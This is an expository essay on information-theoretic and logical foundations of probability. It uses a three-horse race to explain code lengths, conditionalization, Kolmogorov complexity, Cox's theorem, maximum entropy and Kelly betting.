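A defender might try to show that she is inconsistent by making "Bishop or Comet" a message. Suppose a second bookmaker wants to know only whether Archer won. She builds him a separate code from probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5, with lengths of 0.74 bits for yes and 1.32 for no. For naming the winner, she keeps her code with lengths of 1 bit for Archer and 2 each for Bishop and Comet. Each code has a Kraft sum of 1, so neither is wasteful. The probabilities implied by the two codes conflict only if she uses both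 codes for the same task. She can name the winner by sending the yes-or-no answer and then, if Archer lost, one more digit to separate Bishop from Comet. Archer then takes 0.74 bits instead of 1, while Bishop and Comet each take 2.32 instead of 2.

If she plans on the shorter length in every case, she is assuming lengths of 0.74, 2 and 2. Their Kraft sum is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1, which exceeds 1, so no decodable code can have these lengths. But she need not plan that way. She may have two codes, each shorter than the other for some winners. Additivity would follow if a message had to have the same total length whether she sent it whole or in stages, but neither decodability nor dominance requires this.

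Sending messages in stages also produces conditional probabilities. Suppose the clerk sends *a* and then *b*, and chooses the code for *b* after he knows *a*. Lengths add, so the numbers 2^−ℓ multiply:

ℓ(a, b) = ℓ(a) + ℓ(b | a), and therefore Q(b | a) = Q(a, b) / Q(a).

This is the chain rule for codes, and the ratio on the right is the one in the rule of conditionalization. If the code lengths for Archer, Bishop and Comet are 1, 2 and 2 bits, and he first announces whether Comet won, "no" has probability 3/4 and takes 0.415 bits. That leaves 0.585 of Archer's 1 bit and 1.585 of Bishop's 2 bits. These are the ideal lengths for probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, the credences that conditionalization prescribes, so conditionalizing amounts to continuing with the same code after the first announcement.

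The spectator who plans to give all of Comet's share to Bishop switches codes partway through. After "Comet lost" he uses 1 bit for each remaining horse, so his total lengths are 1.415 bits for Archer, 1.415 for Bishop and 2 for Comet. These lengths correspond to probabilities of 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4, which sum to 1, so his plan is not dominated. By his original odds, he uses 1.561 bits on average when he could have used 1.5. This is a real criticism of the plan, but it relies on an average already weighted by his probabilities, whereas Lewis's bookmaker could take £3 from him in every case.

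### Codes for unknown odds

Suppose either Archer or Bishop is lame and cannot win, the clerk doesn't know which, and Comet's chance is 1/2 either way. The possible distributions for Archer, Bishop and Comet are (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½), each with an entropy of 1 bit. A code built for one distribution has no codeword for a horse that can win under the other. A code with equal shares of 1/3 takes 1.585 bits, which exceeds the entropy by 0.585 bits in both cases. Codeword lengths of 2, 2 and 1 bits average 1.5 bits, which reduces the excess to 0.5 bits in both cases.

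No code has a smaller worst case. The probabilities behind it are (¼, ¼, ½), the even mixture of the two hypotheses, which is how a Bayesian would forecast the race if she thought either horse equally likely to be lame. To see why the mixture wins, call it M and average the excess of any code Q over the two hypotheses:

½ D(P₁ ‖ Q) + ½ D(P₂ ‖ Q) = ½ + D(M ‖ Q).

A divergence is never negative, so the average excess is at least half a bit. The worst case can't be smaller than the average, and M achieves half a bit under both hypotheses.

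That half bit is also the mutual information between the winner and the lame horse. Half the time Comet wins, which reveals nothing about which horse is lame. Otherwise the winner's name identifies the lame horse, which provides 1 bit. The redundancy-capacity theorem generalizes this equality. For any family of distributions on finitely many outcomes, the smallest worst-case excess equals the largest mutual information between hypothesis and outcome under any weighting of the hypotheses. If some weighting attains that maximum, the best code is the mixture with those weights. Engineers call the maximum a capacity because they can treat the hypothesis as a signal and the outcome as the output of a noisy channel.

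*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) credits the theorem to Robert Gallager and Boris Ryabko. According to *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013), Neri Merhav and Meir Feder later strengthened it by showing that the mixture code does nearly as well as any decodable code can for most of the family, not just in the worst case.

A further inequality in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* turns this into a dominance result. Let Q be a code that is not a mixture of the hypotheses, and let M* be the mixture with the smallest divergence D(M* ‖ Q). Then for every hypothesis P,

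D(P ‖ Q) ≥ D(P ‖ M*) + D(M* ‖ Q).

So M* has a shorter average length than Q whichever hypothesis is true. The equal-shares code, for example, averages 0.085 bits more than the code with lengths 2, 2, 1 under both hypotheses. The clerk may have no opinion about which horse is lame, but unless he codes as if he had one, another code would have a shorter average length under every hypothesis.

This is the closest of the coding arguments to a coherence theorem for Bayesian belief, but it justifies only the weights over the hypotheses and takes the probabilities inside each hypothesis as given. It also depends on judging codes by their average length. If the clerk instead minimizes his worst-case regret, the equal-shares code is the best possible. Regret is the excess over the shortest length that either hypothesis would have given to the actual winner. That shortest length is 1 bit for every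 horse, so the mixture code has a regret of 1 bit if Archer or Bishop wins, while the equal-shares code has a regret of 0.585 bits whoever wins. The method for finding this code, called normalized maximum likelihood, takes each outcome's highest probability under any hypothesis and divides it by the sum of these highest probabilities. The resulting probability distribution isn't a mixture of the hypotheses, so no prior over them produces it.

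Jorma Rissanen built a method of statistical inference on code lengths in 1978. His principle of minimum description length is to prefer the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of the data, including the digits needed to state the hypothesis. Suppose Archer won 80 of the last 100 races. Recording his wins and losses takes 100 binary digits with a code based on even odds, and about 72 with a code based on odds of 80 to 20. Stating which of the 101 possible win counts applies takes another 6.7, for a total of about 79, so the odds of 80 to 20 give the shorter description. If Archer had won 55 races, the same method would take 99.3 + 6.7 = 106 digits, and even odds would be better.

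The penalty discourages the choice of hypothesis families so rich that they can fit any data. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) measures a family's richness by its least worst-case excess, because it is harder to find one code that suits every member when the members are more varied.

Rissanen saw a probability model as a device for writing shorter descriptions, and did not think that data had to come from a true distribution. His principle is perhaps the purest example of an interpretation of probability without belief or chance. But by the standard of dominance, the two-part description is not the best available, because it reserves a codeword for the same record under each of the 101 counts and uses only the shortest. Averaging the probabilities that all the counts give to a record yields another code, which is again a Bayesian mixture. It is never longer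 than the two-part description, and is shorter whenever more than one count could have produced the record.

### Programs as descriptions

The mixture needs a list of hypotheses. Ray Solomonoff proposed to use every hypothesis that a computer program can express. He published the idea in 1960 and a fuller account in 1964, according to the encyclopedia article *Kolmogorov complexity*. In the modern version, which Leonid Levin completed, the programs of a fixed universal computer form a prefix code, so that no complete program is the beginning of another. Each program of length ℓ gets the weight 2^−ℓ, and the universal prior of an output *x* is the total weight of the programs that print it:

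m(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all programs *p* that print *x*.

Kraft's inequality guarantees that these weights sum to at most 1. Short programs get the most weight, so the prior favours outputs with simple descriptions. The length of the shortest program that prints *x* is its Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a million 0s has low complexity because a short loop prints it, but most strings of a million digits have no program much shorter than themselves. The forum post *Kolmogorov's theory of algorithmic probability* lists Levin's coding theorem among the subject's fundamental results. The theorem is that the ideal code length for *x* under the universal prior, −log₂ m(x), differs from the complexity of *x* by at most a constant.

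The universal prior is attractive because, given enough data, it does almost as well as any computable distribution. If a computable distribution P has a program of *k* digits, one way to describe *x* is to state that program and then use the code for P. So −log₂ m(x) exceeds the ideal length under P by at most about *k* bits on any data. Over a million races this excess is tiny, even though the clerk doesn't know P.

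An object's complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it, depends on the computer that runs the program. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, a translation of a 1965 paper, proves the invariance theorem, which limits this dependence. A program for one universal computer also runs on another with a translator in front of it, so complexities on the two computers differ by at most the length of a translator, whatever the object. Kolmogorov expected reasonable choices of computer to give complexities that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so he considered the complexity of *War and Peace* to be uniquely defined for practical purposes. He also doubted that anyone could remove the remaining dependence without "explicit arbitrariness".

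Hundreds of bits matter a great deal in a prior, because a difference of 100 bits in program length changes the weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. One can design a universal computer on which the single digit 0 is a complete program that prints "Comet", which gives Comet at least half of the total weight at the start. A long enough record would correct this initial bias, but the theory provides no grounds for calling it irrational.

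Nobody can calculate the universal prior, because no general method can determine which programs will finish. Some programs run forever and print nothing, so the weights of the outputs add up to less than 1 and must be rescaled to give probabilities.

### Information before probability

Kolmogorov also wanted to use program lengths to define information itself. In the 1965 paper he pointed out that information can be measured by counting alone. Picking out one of N possibilities takes log₂ N bits, and this is logically independent of any assumption about probabilities. He also questioned what Shannon's definition could mean for a single object such as *War and Peace*, since applying it seems to require placing the book in a set of "possible novels" and giving that set a probability distribution. Complexity measures the information in the book without such a set or distribution. Kolmogorov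 (1968), in *Logical Basis for Information Theory and Probability Theory*, concluded that the basic concepts of information theory "must and can be founded without recourse to the probability theory".

Kolmogorov uses the same ideas to define randomness, treating a binary string as random if no program much shorter than the string produces it. Most strings are random in this sense because there are so few short programs. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than ten digits shorter than themselves. A random string must have about as many 1s as 0s, because a long string with a clearly unequal split has a shorter description. For example, a string of 10,000 digits with 6,000 ones can be described by giving the number of ones and the string's place in a list of all strings with that number. This takes about 9,717 digits, plus a fixed program that reads them.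 Counting strings and programs therefore gives a regularity that probability theory derives from independent tosses of a fair coin.

The lengths of shortest programs, however, follow the rules of conditional probability only approximately. Kolmogorov found that the chain rule, by which the information in a pair is the information in *x* plus the information in *y* given *x*, holds for shortest programs only up to an error that grows with the logarithm of the quantities involved. The rule held exactly for the clerk's codes because the clerk defined the code for the second message as the remainder of a joint code. Each shortest program is a separate optimum, so the lengths need not add up exactly.

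In 1970 Kolmogorov prepared a lecture for the International Congress of Mathematicians in Nice, later published as Kolmogorov (1983), *Combinatorial foundations of information theory and the calculus of probabilities*. Its best-known conclusion is that information theory must come before probability theory and not rest on it. *Kolmogorov's legacy* (2020) describes this as paradoxical, since Kolmogorov himself had given probability its axioms, and contrasts him with Shannon, for whom probability came first.

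Readers disagree about how far Kolmogorov meant to go. *Kolmogorov's aporia and solution by construction of a relativized and quantified concept* (2009) takes the lecture to rule out applying his own axioms to factual problems. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff call him ambiguous and quote a passage from the same paper in which he sees "no need whatsoever to change the established construction" of mathematical probability. He added that he did not regard his work on complexity as a necessary foundation for it. The two remarks are compatible if the priority concerns what probability statements mean when applied to real sequences, and the 1933 axioms stand as pure mathematics. On this reading, Kolmogorov interpreted randomness in terms of information but did not claim to derive the axioms from it.

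Ingarden and Urbanik (1962), in *Information without probability*, had already proposed to treat information as a notion in its own right, and Ingarden (1965), in *Simplified axioms for information without probability*, returned to the project. The race shows how probabilities might emerge from such a starting point. Suppose one accepts as basic facts that it takes 1.5 bits to identify the winner, 1 bit to find out whether Archer won, and 1 bit to separate Bishop from Comet once Archer has lost. The last cost arises only when Archer loses, so

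1.5 = 1 + P(Archer loses) × 1,

and the probability that Archer loses must be 1/2. Here the probability is a ratio of amounts of information. But the equation treats the cost of the second question as a weighted average, and probabilities are the weights. A sceptic about probability would want to know why information should combine by weighted averages at all, so the axioms for information would have to justify this without borrowing it from Shannon.

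### Summaries of evidence

Information theory can also single out probabilities without using codewords. Kolmogorov remarked in 1965 that a map carries a good deal of information about a region, though the fine structure of its paper and ink is unrelated to that of the ground. In a post written before his 2021 essay on utility and description length, John Wentworth asked what separates a map from the raw data behind it. His example is a fleet of cars that photograph the streets of New York every few feet. A street map made from the photographs discards nearly all of the data, but a good one keeps whatever is relevant to the questions people will use it to answer.

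Wentworth's theorem covers the simplest case, a single yes-or-no question *q* and some data X. He treats the probability P(q | X) as a number calculated from the data. This number keeps all the information in X about *q*. It is also minimal, meaning that it can be calculated from any other summary of X that keeps all of that information. Wentworth described probability in this role as a minimal map.

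Suppose a spectator at the morning gallop notes whether Archer was fast or slow and whether the ground was dry or wet. The four combinations are equally likely, and *q* is the proposition that Archer will win.

| Data X | P(q \| X) |
|---|---|
| Fast, dry | 0.9 |
| Fast, wet | 0.9 |
| Slow, dry | 0.1 |
| Slow, wet | 0.1 |

Before seeing the gallop, the spectator's probability for a win is 0.5, so her uncertainty about *q* is 1 bit. Afterwards her probability is 0.9 or 0.1, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so the data carry 0.531 bits about *q*. The data take 2 bits to record, while the probability takes only 1 bit because its two values occur equally often. The probability still carries all 0.531 bits about *q*, because it omits only the state of the ground, which made no difference.

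The probability P(*q* | X) contains everything in the data X that is relevant to *q*. To see why, suppose someone calculates P(*q* | X), gets 0.9, and then loses the data. Given only that the calculation came to 0.9, their probability for *q* is still 0.9, because it is an average over data values that all give 0.9. They are therefore exactly as uncertain about *q* with the number alone as they were with the data. Wentworth extended this result to unfinished calculations, showing that the intermediate results also contain everything relevant to *q* if they are enough to finish the calculation.

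He used the data processing inequality for minimality. Under this inequality, processing data cannot increase the information they carry about a question. A summary g(X) keeps all the information in X about *q* only if X adds none once g(X) is known. In that case P(q | X) equals P(q | g(X)), which anyone can calculate from the summary alone. If she records only whether the gallop was both fast and dry, a "no" combines one case where the probability is 0.9 with two where it is 0.1. Her probability after a "no" is then 0.37, and the information about *q* falls from 0.531 bits to 0.17. A summary that keeps all 0.531 bits has to separate fast from slow.

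Wentworth concluded from this that probabilities directly represent information, and that this interpretation makes sense without endlessly repeated experiments or agents who have beliefs. It might therefore apply to simple mechanical processes that make maps of the world.

A commenter objected that P(q | X) also contains the prior probability of *q*, which doesn't come from X. Averaging P(q | X) over the data recovers this prior, which is 0.5 here. Suppose 90% of winners and 10% of losers still gallop fast, but Archer's prior chance of winning is 0.1. A fast gallop then gives a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9, and a slow one gives 0.012 instead of 0.1. The commenter compared a prior to the origin of a coordinate system, which physicists choose freely but can't easily do without.

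Wentworth largely accepted the complaint and replied that he had never meant to get rid of priors. The commenter then asked what a prior could be without something like an agent with beliefs. One reply offered frequencies as an example, but frequencies depend on the repeated experiments that the interpretation was supposed to avoid.

The theorem also assumes a joint distribution over *q* and X. Mutual information is a function of that distribution, and both halves of the proof use conditional probabilities. So the result explains what a probability does for someone who already has a probability model, and someone who doubts that beliefs should take the form of probabilities can't state the theorem.

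The theorem also doesn't single out probabilities from other numbers that carry the same information. Wentworth noted that every minimal lossless summary is a reversible transformation of P(q | X), so the log-odds, log₂ [p / (1 − p)], would serve just as well. Log-odds also separate the evidence from the prior, since a fast gallop adds 3.17 and a slow one subtracts 3.17, whatever the prior was. The words "fast" and "slow" would also work as a summary. The theorem determines which data values belong together, but something else has to determine which numbers to assign to the groups. If the spectator at the three-horse race squared all her probabilities, she would have 1/16 for Bishop, 1/16 for Comet and 1/4 for "Bishop or Comet". These numbers violate additivity, but she would have lost no information, because she could recover all her probabilities from them.

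## Do rules of consistent reasoning and maximum entropy offer another route?

The spectator who squared her probabilities lost no information, although her numbers were no longer additive. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox published a theorem that explains why such numbers may be harmless. Degrees of belief that follow a few rules of consistent reasoning are probabilities up to a change of scale. Another physicist, Edwin Jaynes, made this theorem the first half of a programme for treating probability as an extension of logic. The second half, the principle of maximum entropy, selects the probabilities to start from. People who want to ground probability in information instead of gambling often have Jaynes in mind, but only the maximum entropy half of his programme uses information theory.

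### Cox's theorem

In *Probability Theory*, Jaynes (2003) imagines designing a robot that reasons sensibly about propositions that are either true or false. He wants it to represent the plausibility of each proposition by a real number and to agree with common sense about which way evidence points. He also wants it to be consistent, meaning that it gets the same result whenever it can reach a conclusion in more than one way, uses all its relevant evidence, and assigns equal plausibilities in equivalent states of knowledge.

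The theorem turns these wishes into two fixed functions. One gives the plausibility of "not A" from the plausibility of A. The other, written ∘, gives the plausibility of "A and B" from the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A. Suppose the robot considers whether Archer is fit, whether he will start well if fit, and whether he will win if both are true, with plausibilities x, y and z. It can combine the first two and then add the third, or combine the last two and then add the first. Consistency requires

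(x ∘ y) ∘ z = x ∘ (y ∘ z).

This is the associativity equation. If ∘ is continuous and strictly increasing, every solution has the form g(x ∘ y) = g(x) + g(y) for some increasing function g. Defining w(x) as the exponential of g(x) turns the sum into a product, w(x ∘ y) = w(x) × w(y), so plausibilities on the new scale obey the product rule of probability. Similar reasoning about negation shows that w(A)^r + w(not A)^r = 1 for some constant r. As *Natural information measures in Cox' approach for contextual probabilistic theories* (2015) explains, one can absorb r by calling w^r the probability. The spectator with squared credences has 1/4 for Archer and 1/4 for "Bishop or Comet". Taking square roots gives 1/2 and 1/2, so she passes.

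The other spectator gives 1/2 to Archer, 1/4 to Bishop, 1/4 to Comet and 2/5 to "Bishop or Comet". She may break the rule that the plausibility of a proposition determines the plausibility of its negation. If she thinks Bishop and Comet are equally likely to win once Archer has lost, she will probably put each at 1/2 in that case. Bishop's winning then has a plausibility of 1/2, and so does its negation. But Archer's winning also had a plausibility of 1/2, and its negation had 2/5, so no single function gives both results. This inconsistency is in her beliefs and doesn't depend on bets, so the argument applies equally to someone with no preferences. She could avoid it by putting Bishop and Comet at 0.45 each once Archer has lost. Her numbers could then be rescaled into probabilities, for example 0.56 for Archer and 0.22 for each of the others.

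Cox's theorem assumes that a proposition's plausibility determines the plausibility of its negation, which is open to question. Terenin and Draper (2015) defend this assumption in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* by noting that each proposition has exactly one negation, but this doesn't imply that equally plausible propositions have equally plausible negations. The theorem also requires plausibility to be a single real number, which rules out representing uncertainty by an interval, as in Dempster–Shafer theory.

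These assumptions do not include any quantity of information. Although −g adds up in the same way as the clerk's code lengths, g is only a step in the proof, and the theorem involves no encoding. The "information" that Jaynes's robot reasons from is evidence in the everyday sense.

### A counterexample with twelve points

Cox's proof needs the associativity equation to hold for all values of x, y and z, but consistency requires it only for values that occur together in one chain of propositions. Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, shows that this difference matters, using twelve weighted possibilities in four groups of three. Within each group, he considers the plausibility of the first possibility given the first two, and of the first two given all three. Combining these should give the plausibility of the first given all three.

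| Relative weights in the group | First, given the first two | First two, given all three | First, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

Ordinary probabilities would put 3/19 in the last row. Halpern moves a tiny weight δ from the first possibility to the second, but only when all three are still open. The result of combining 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 then depends on the grouping. Starting with the first pair gives 3/11 ∘ 11/19 = 3/19, while starting with the last pair gives 3/5 ∘ 5/19 = (3 − δ)/19. So ∘ isn't associative, and no change of scale can turn these plausibilities into probabilities.

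Yet these plausibilities satisfy the assumptions. A smooth, increasing function combines them, the plausibility of a negation is always one minus that of the proposition, and plausibilities are additive on any fixed evidence. The conflict never appears because the values 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 never occur in a single chain. A bookmaker could still use Lewis's Dutch book to exploit someone who planned to change their credences in this way, but only for a tiny sum.

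Jeff Paris had already closed the gap in 1994 by assuming that, for any three values, some chain of propositions has plausibilities arbitrarily close to them, which requires infinitely many propositions. Kevin Van Horn's version has a similar restriction, and according to Terenin and Draper neither version covers the roll of two fair dice. This is awkward for Jaynes, who insisted on starting from finite sets. Cox himself was less careless than the counterexample suggests, because he had seen the need to assume associativity for all values, a point Halpern credits to Paul Snow in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*.

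Terenin and Draper propose a different repair. They require the same rules to work if the whole problem is repeated, with the plausibility of A in one run and B in another given by x ∘ y. Three runs of Halpern's problem could then supply 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 together, and the conflict would appear. Their version covers finite problems, and with an added continuity axiom it also gives countable additivity, which Jaynes's version does not. However, it relies on an assumption about repetitions, and someone with beliefs about a single race could reasonably ask why those beliefs must also fit three unconnected copies of it. The usual regularity conditions are still needed too. For example, if the plausibility of "A and B" is the smaller of the two inputs, the rule is associative, but it isn't strictly increasing and doesn't lead to probabilities.

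### Jaynes's die

Cox's rules relate probabilities to each other but don't determine which ones to start with. To choose those, Jaynes used maximum entropy, which selects the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that fit what one knows. Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* traces his standard illustration to his 1962 lectures at Brandeis University. A die has averaged 4.5 over many tosses, instead of the 3.5 expected of a fair die, and the problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next toss knowing only this average.

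Many distributions have a mean of 4.5. In the third one below, the probability of face n is (12n − 7)/210, which increases linearly with n. The online notes *maximum entropy* take this example from Jaynes.

| Probabilities of faces 1 to 6 | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.000 |
| 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.000 |
| 0.024, 0.081, 0.138, 0.195, 0.252, 0.310 | 2.302 |
| 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240, 0.347 | 2.328 |

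The last row is the maximum. To derive it, take a little probability from one face and give half of it to each neighbouring face. This changes neither the total nor the mean. At the maximum, such a shift can't raise the entropy in either direction, and calculus shows that this happens only when

p(n)² = p(n − 1) × p(n + 1).

Each probability is therefore the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio x, so p(n) = xⁿ / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. A mean of 4.5 requires x ≈ 1.449. Fixing the average of any other quantity gives the same exponential form, with that quantity in the exponent.

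The straight line has almost as much entropy, and it fits the only known fact equally well. Anyone arguing for maximum entropy has to explain why the geometric sequence is better.

### The best code in the worst case

One explanation comes from coding. The ideal code lengths for the six probabilities in the last row are 4.20, 3.67, 3.13, 2.60, 2.06 and 1.52 bits, which fall by 0.535 bits from each face to the next. Because the steps are equal, the average length depends only on the die's mean. It is 2.328 bits for every die with mean 4.5, even one that shows only 4 and 5. Any other code averages more than 2.328 bits for at least one of these dice, the one that follows the geometric sequence. The straight line's code, for example, also averages 2.80 bits for a die that shows 1 three times in ten and 6 otherwise.

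Maximum entropy therefore gives the code with the smallest worst-case average length. Flemming Topsøe obtained this result in 1979. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, by Grünwald and Dawid, develops it as a game against Nature. Nature picks a distribution that fits the constraint, a decision maker picks a forecast, and the loss is the logarithmic score. The maximum entropy distribution is the best strategy for both players. Grünwald and Dawid present this as a plausible justification for the maximum entropy principle, though they neither advocate nor criticize the principle itself.

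The justification depends on guarding against the worst case and on using the logarithmic score. The clerk who didn't know which horse was lame also guarded against the worst case, but he minimized the excess over the entropy, whereas the criterion here is total length. Grünwald and Dawid generalize the game to other losses, each with its own version of entropy. For squared error (the Brier score), the entropy is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, and maximizing it for the die with mean 4.5 gives exactly the straight line. So a clerk who pays for every binary digit has a reason to prefer the geometric sequence, but a weather forecaster whose employer uses the Brier score does not.

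### Axioms for choosing a distribution

John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried to do without a loss function. In 1980 they considered rules that take a starting distribution and a constraint, then choose a new distribution by minimizing some quantity. They required four things:

- the rule gives a unique answer;
- the answer doesn't depend on the coordinates used to describe the problem;
- separate information about independent systems gives the same answer whether one treats the systems separately or jointly;
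- information about one subset of the possibilities gives the same answer within that subset whether one treats it alone or as part of the whole.

They concluded that any such rule is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the starting distribution. If that distribution is uniform, this is the same as maximizing entropy.

Jos Uffink objected in 1995 that the third requirement, as Shore and Johnson used it, goes beyond consistency. Suppose one learns the averages of two dice and nothing about how they are connected. Their rule makes the dice independent. But a magnet might link the dice, and having no evidence of a link is different from having evidence that there isn't one. Uffink showed that if a rule only has to preserve independence that is already known, a family of rules meets the requirements, each maximizing a different Rényi entropy. One maximizes Shannon's entropy. Another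 minimizes the sum of squared probabilities, so it selects the straight line again.

For averages above about 4.67, the line's rule gives face 1 a probability of zero, although nobody has ruled that face out. This is a sensible reason to dislike the rule, but it depends on a judgement about how probabilities should represent ignorance, which someone could reject without contradicting themselves.

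### The clash with conditionalization

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued in 1971 that maximum entropy conflicts with the ordinary rules of probability. Before hearing the average, someone who follows the principle gives every face a probability of 1/6. Afterwards, her probabilities will form a geometric sequence, whatever the average is. If she is conditionalizing, her present probability for each face must be an average of the probabilities she might adopt, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to adopt each one. But in a geometric sequence, faces 1 and 3 together have more than twice the probability of face 2, unless all the faces are equal. With a mean of 4.5, for example, faces 1 and 3 together have a probability of 0.169, while twice the probability of face 2 is 0.158. At present she gives faces 1 and 3 together exactly twice the probability of face 2, so she must already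 be certain that the average will be 3.5.

Defenders reply that a constraint on an expected value isn't an event in the space of outcomes, so it has no prior probability and conditionalization doesn't apply to it. This may be right for some constraints, but the average of a recorded series of tosses is a fact about those tosses, and a Bayesian can condition on it.

Doing so gives different answers depending on the prior. Suppose she starts by treating every sequence of faces as equally likely. Most sequences with an average of 4.5 have frequencies close to the geometric ones. Over 1,000 tosses, tens of millions of times more sequences have these frequencies than have the straight line's. But the same prior makes the tosses independent, so the next toss still has a probability of 1/6 for each face. The geometric sequence describes a toss picked at random from the record, but the problem is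 about the next toss. A reader of the forum post *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* makes a similar point about a robot in Jaynes's book that never learns from experience because it gives all sequences equal probability.

A Bayesian who is uncertain about a die's bias can learn, but she needn't agree with maximum entropy. Take a die with sides numbered 1 to 3 and a long-run average of 2. Its probabilities must be t, 1 − 2t and t, with t between 0 and 1/2. Maximum entropy gives each side 1/3. A Bayesian who began with a uniform prior over all possible biases now spreads her belief evenly over t, so she gives the sides 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. For Jaynes's six-sided die, *Dice, entropy, and likelihood* (Frieden, 1985) reports Bayesian answers that differ radically from the maximum entropy one.

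Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem, from 1981, uses a constraint that is harder to treat as an event. Judy is a lost soldier who gives probability 1/2 to being in Blue territory and 1/2 to being in Red, and each territory has two equally likely halves. Her headquarters radios that if she is in Red, the odds are three to one that she is in a particular half of it. Intuitively, this should not change her credence that she is in Red. But minimizing the divergence from her old credences raises her credence in Blue to 0.533. The divergence due to changing the odds within Red is weighted by the probability of Red, so moving some probability to Blue reduces the total. Any uneven odds have this effect, whichever half they favour.

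A defender of the divergence rule can point to the extreme case, where headquarters tells Judy that she is certainly not in one half of Red. The rule then gives Blue a probability of 2/3, as does conditionalization, which leaves three equally likely areas, two of them Blue. So perhaps a weaker message should move her part of the way. But if she knows that headquarters will send some uneven odds, she can predict before hearing them that her credence in Blue will rise. The spectator had the same problem when her friend could name either of two losing horses, and the same remedy works here. Judy can include the possible messages among the outcomes and conditionalize on the one that arrives. What she should believe then depends on how headquarters chooses its messages, and the divergence rule is no longer needed.

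Jaynes assigns Bayesian calculation and maximum entropy to different stages of inquiry. Bayesian calculation needs a model and prior probabilities, and he calls it potentially speculative because the model may go beyond the data. Maximum entropy needs only a list of possible outcomes and some data, so he considers it safer when one knows little else. This separates the methods in practice but doesn't explain why they should disagree about the same average. Both methods also start with probability distributions, so maximum entropy can't show that beliefs must be probabilities, which only Cox's theorem is meant to show.

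### Jaynes on de Finetti

To his surprise, Jaynes sided with Kolmogorov over de Finetti on nearly all technical questions, though he thought Kolmogorov's system left out half the subject, which is how to assign probabilities from incomplete information. Jaynes and de Finetti both treated probability as a way of reasoning under uncertainty instead of a frequency, and for some time Jaynes believed their views were close. He eventually found "little more than a loose philosophical agreement" between them.

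Jaynes's technical dispute with de Finetti in his preface concerns infinite sets. De Finetti required additivity only for finitely many events, which allows a lottery over all the whole numbers in which each number has probability zero. Jaynes blamed this approach for many needless paradoxes and accepted infinite sets only as limits of finite ones. On his view, the probability that a whole number is even has no definite value until someone specifies the limiting process, and different processes can give any value between 0 and 1. This criticism does not affect the Dutch book theorem for finitely many bets.

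Jaynes discusses coherence in an appendix. Velupillai (2015), in *de Finetti's theory of probability and its Jaynesian critique*, describes Jaynes's objections there as "aesthetic, strategic and pragmatic" and defends de Finetti against them. None of those words describes a logical error in the betting argument. Terenin and Draper also note that Jaynes's and de Finetti's own versions of their systems each yield all of Kolmogorov's axioms except countable additivity, and that a continuity assumption can supply the missing axiom in either one.

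## Which foundation for probability is stronger?

A gambler's profit and a telegraph clerk's savings can be the same number, although Wentworth's comparison treats bets and codes as rivals. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, found the connection eight years after Shannon founded information theory. Shannon had defined a rate of transmission for noisy channels, and its meaning depended on a theorem about codes. Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) gave the rate a meaning that doesn't require a code, in terms of the growth of a gambler's money.

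### Profits measured in bits

Suppose a bookmaker offers three-for-one on each of Archer, Bishop and Comet, so a winning £1 stake returns £3. Before each race a gambler divides all her money among the horses in fixed shares b(x), and afterwards she bets again with whatever she has. This isn't reckless, because a third on each horse would simply give her money back. A win by horse *x* multiplies her capital by 3b(x), so after *n* races in which each horse *x* has won N(x) times,

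Vₙ / V₀ = Π [3 b(x)]^N(x).

Taking logarithms and dividing by *n* gives the number of doublings per race. In a long series the frequencies N(x)/n approach the probabilities P(x), so the rate approaches

G = log₂ 3 + Σ P(x) log₂ b(x) = log₂ 3 − H(P) − D(P ‖ b).

The gambler controls only the last term, which is zero when her shares equal the probabilities. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, she should therefore stake half her money on Archer and a quarter on each of the others. Her growth rate is 1.585 − 1.5 = 0.085, so her capital doubles about every twelve races.

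The clerk saves the same 0.085 digits per race on average by using code lengths of 1, 2 and 2 digits instead of a code for equally likely horses, which takes 1.585. The two quantities also agree in each race. When Archer wins, her capital grows by a factor of 1.5, or 0.585 doublings, and the clerk saves 0.585 digits. When another horse wins, she keeps three quarters of her money, a loss of 0.415 doublings, and the clerk uses 0.415 more digits than the equal code would. Over eight races in which Archer wins four and the others two each, her capital grows by a factor of 1.60. The record takes 12 digits instead of 12.68, and the saving of 0.68 digits matches her growth because 2^0.68 is 1.60.

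*A resource theory of gambling* (Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim, 2025) shows that this equality holds for any finite series, without requiring a true distribution. The gambler's capital is multiplied by the probability of the whole series of winners calculated from her shares, divided by the probability calculated from the bookmaker's odds. Iyengar and Cover (2000) describe Kelly's result as a duality because the entropy rate and the growth rate add up to a constant, here 1.585.

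Suppose the gambler learns over a private wire before each race whether Archer will win. If he will, she bets everything on him and triples her money. If he won't, she splits it between the other two horses and multiplies it by 1.5. Her growth rate rises from 0.085 to 1.085, an increase of 1 bit, which equals the mutual information between the message and the winner. Kelly proved that the increase always equals the mutual information when the bookmaker takes no cut.

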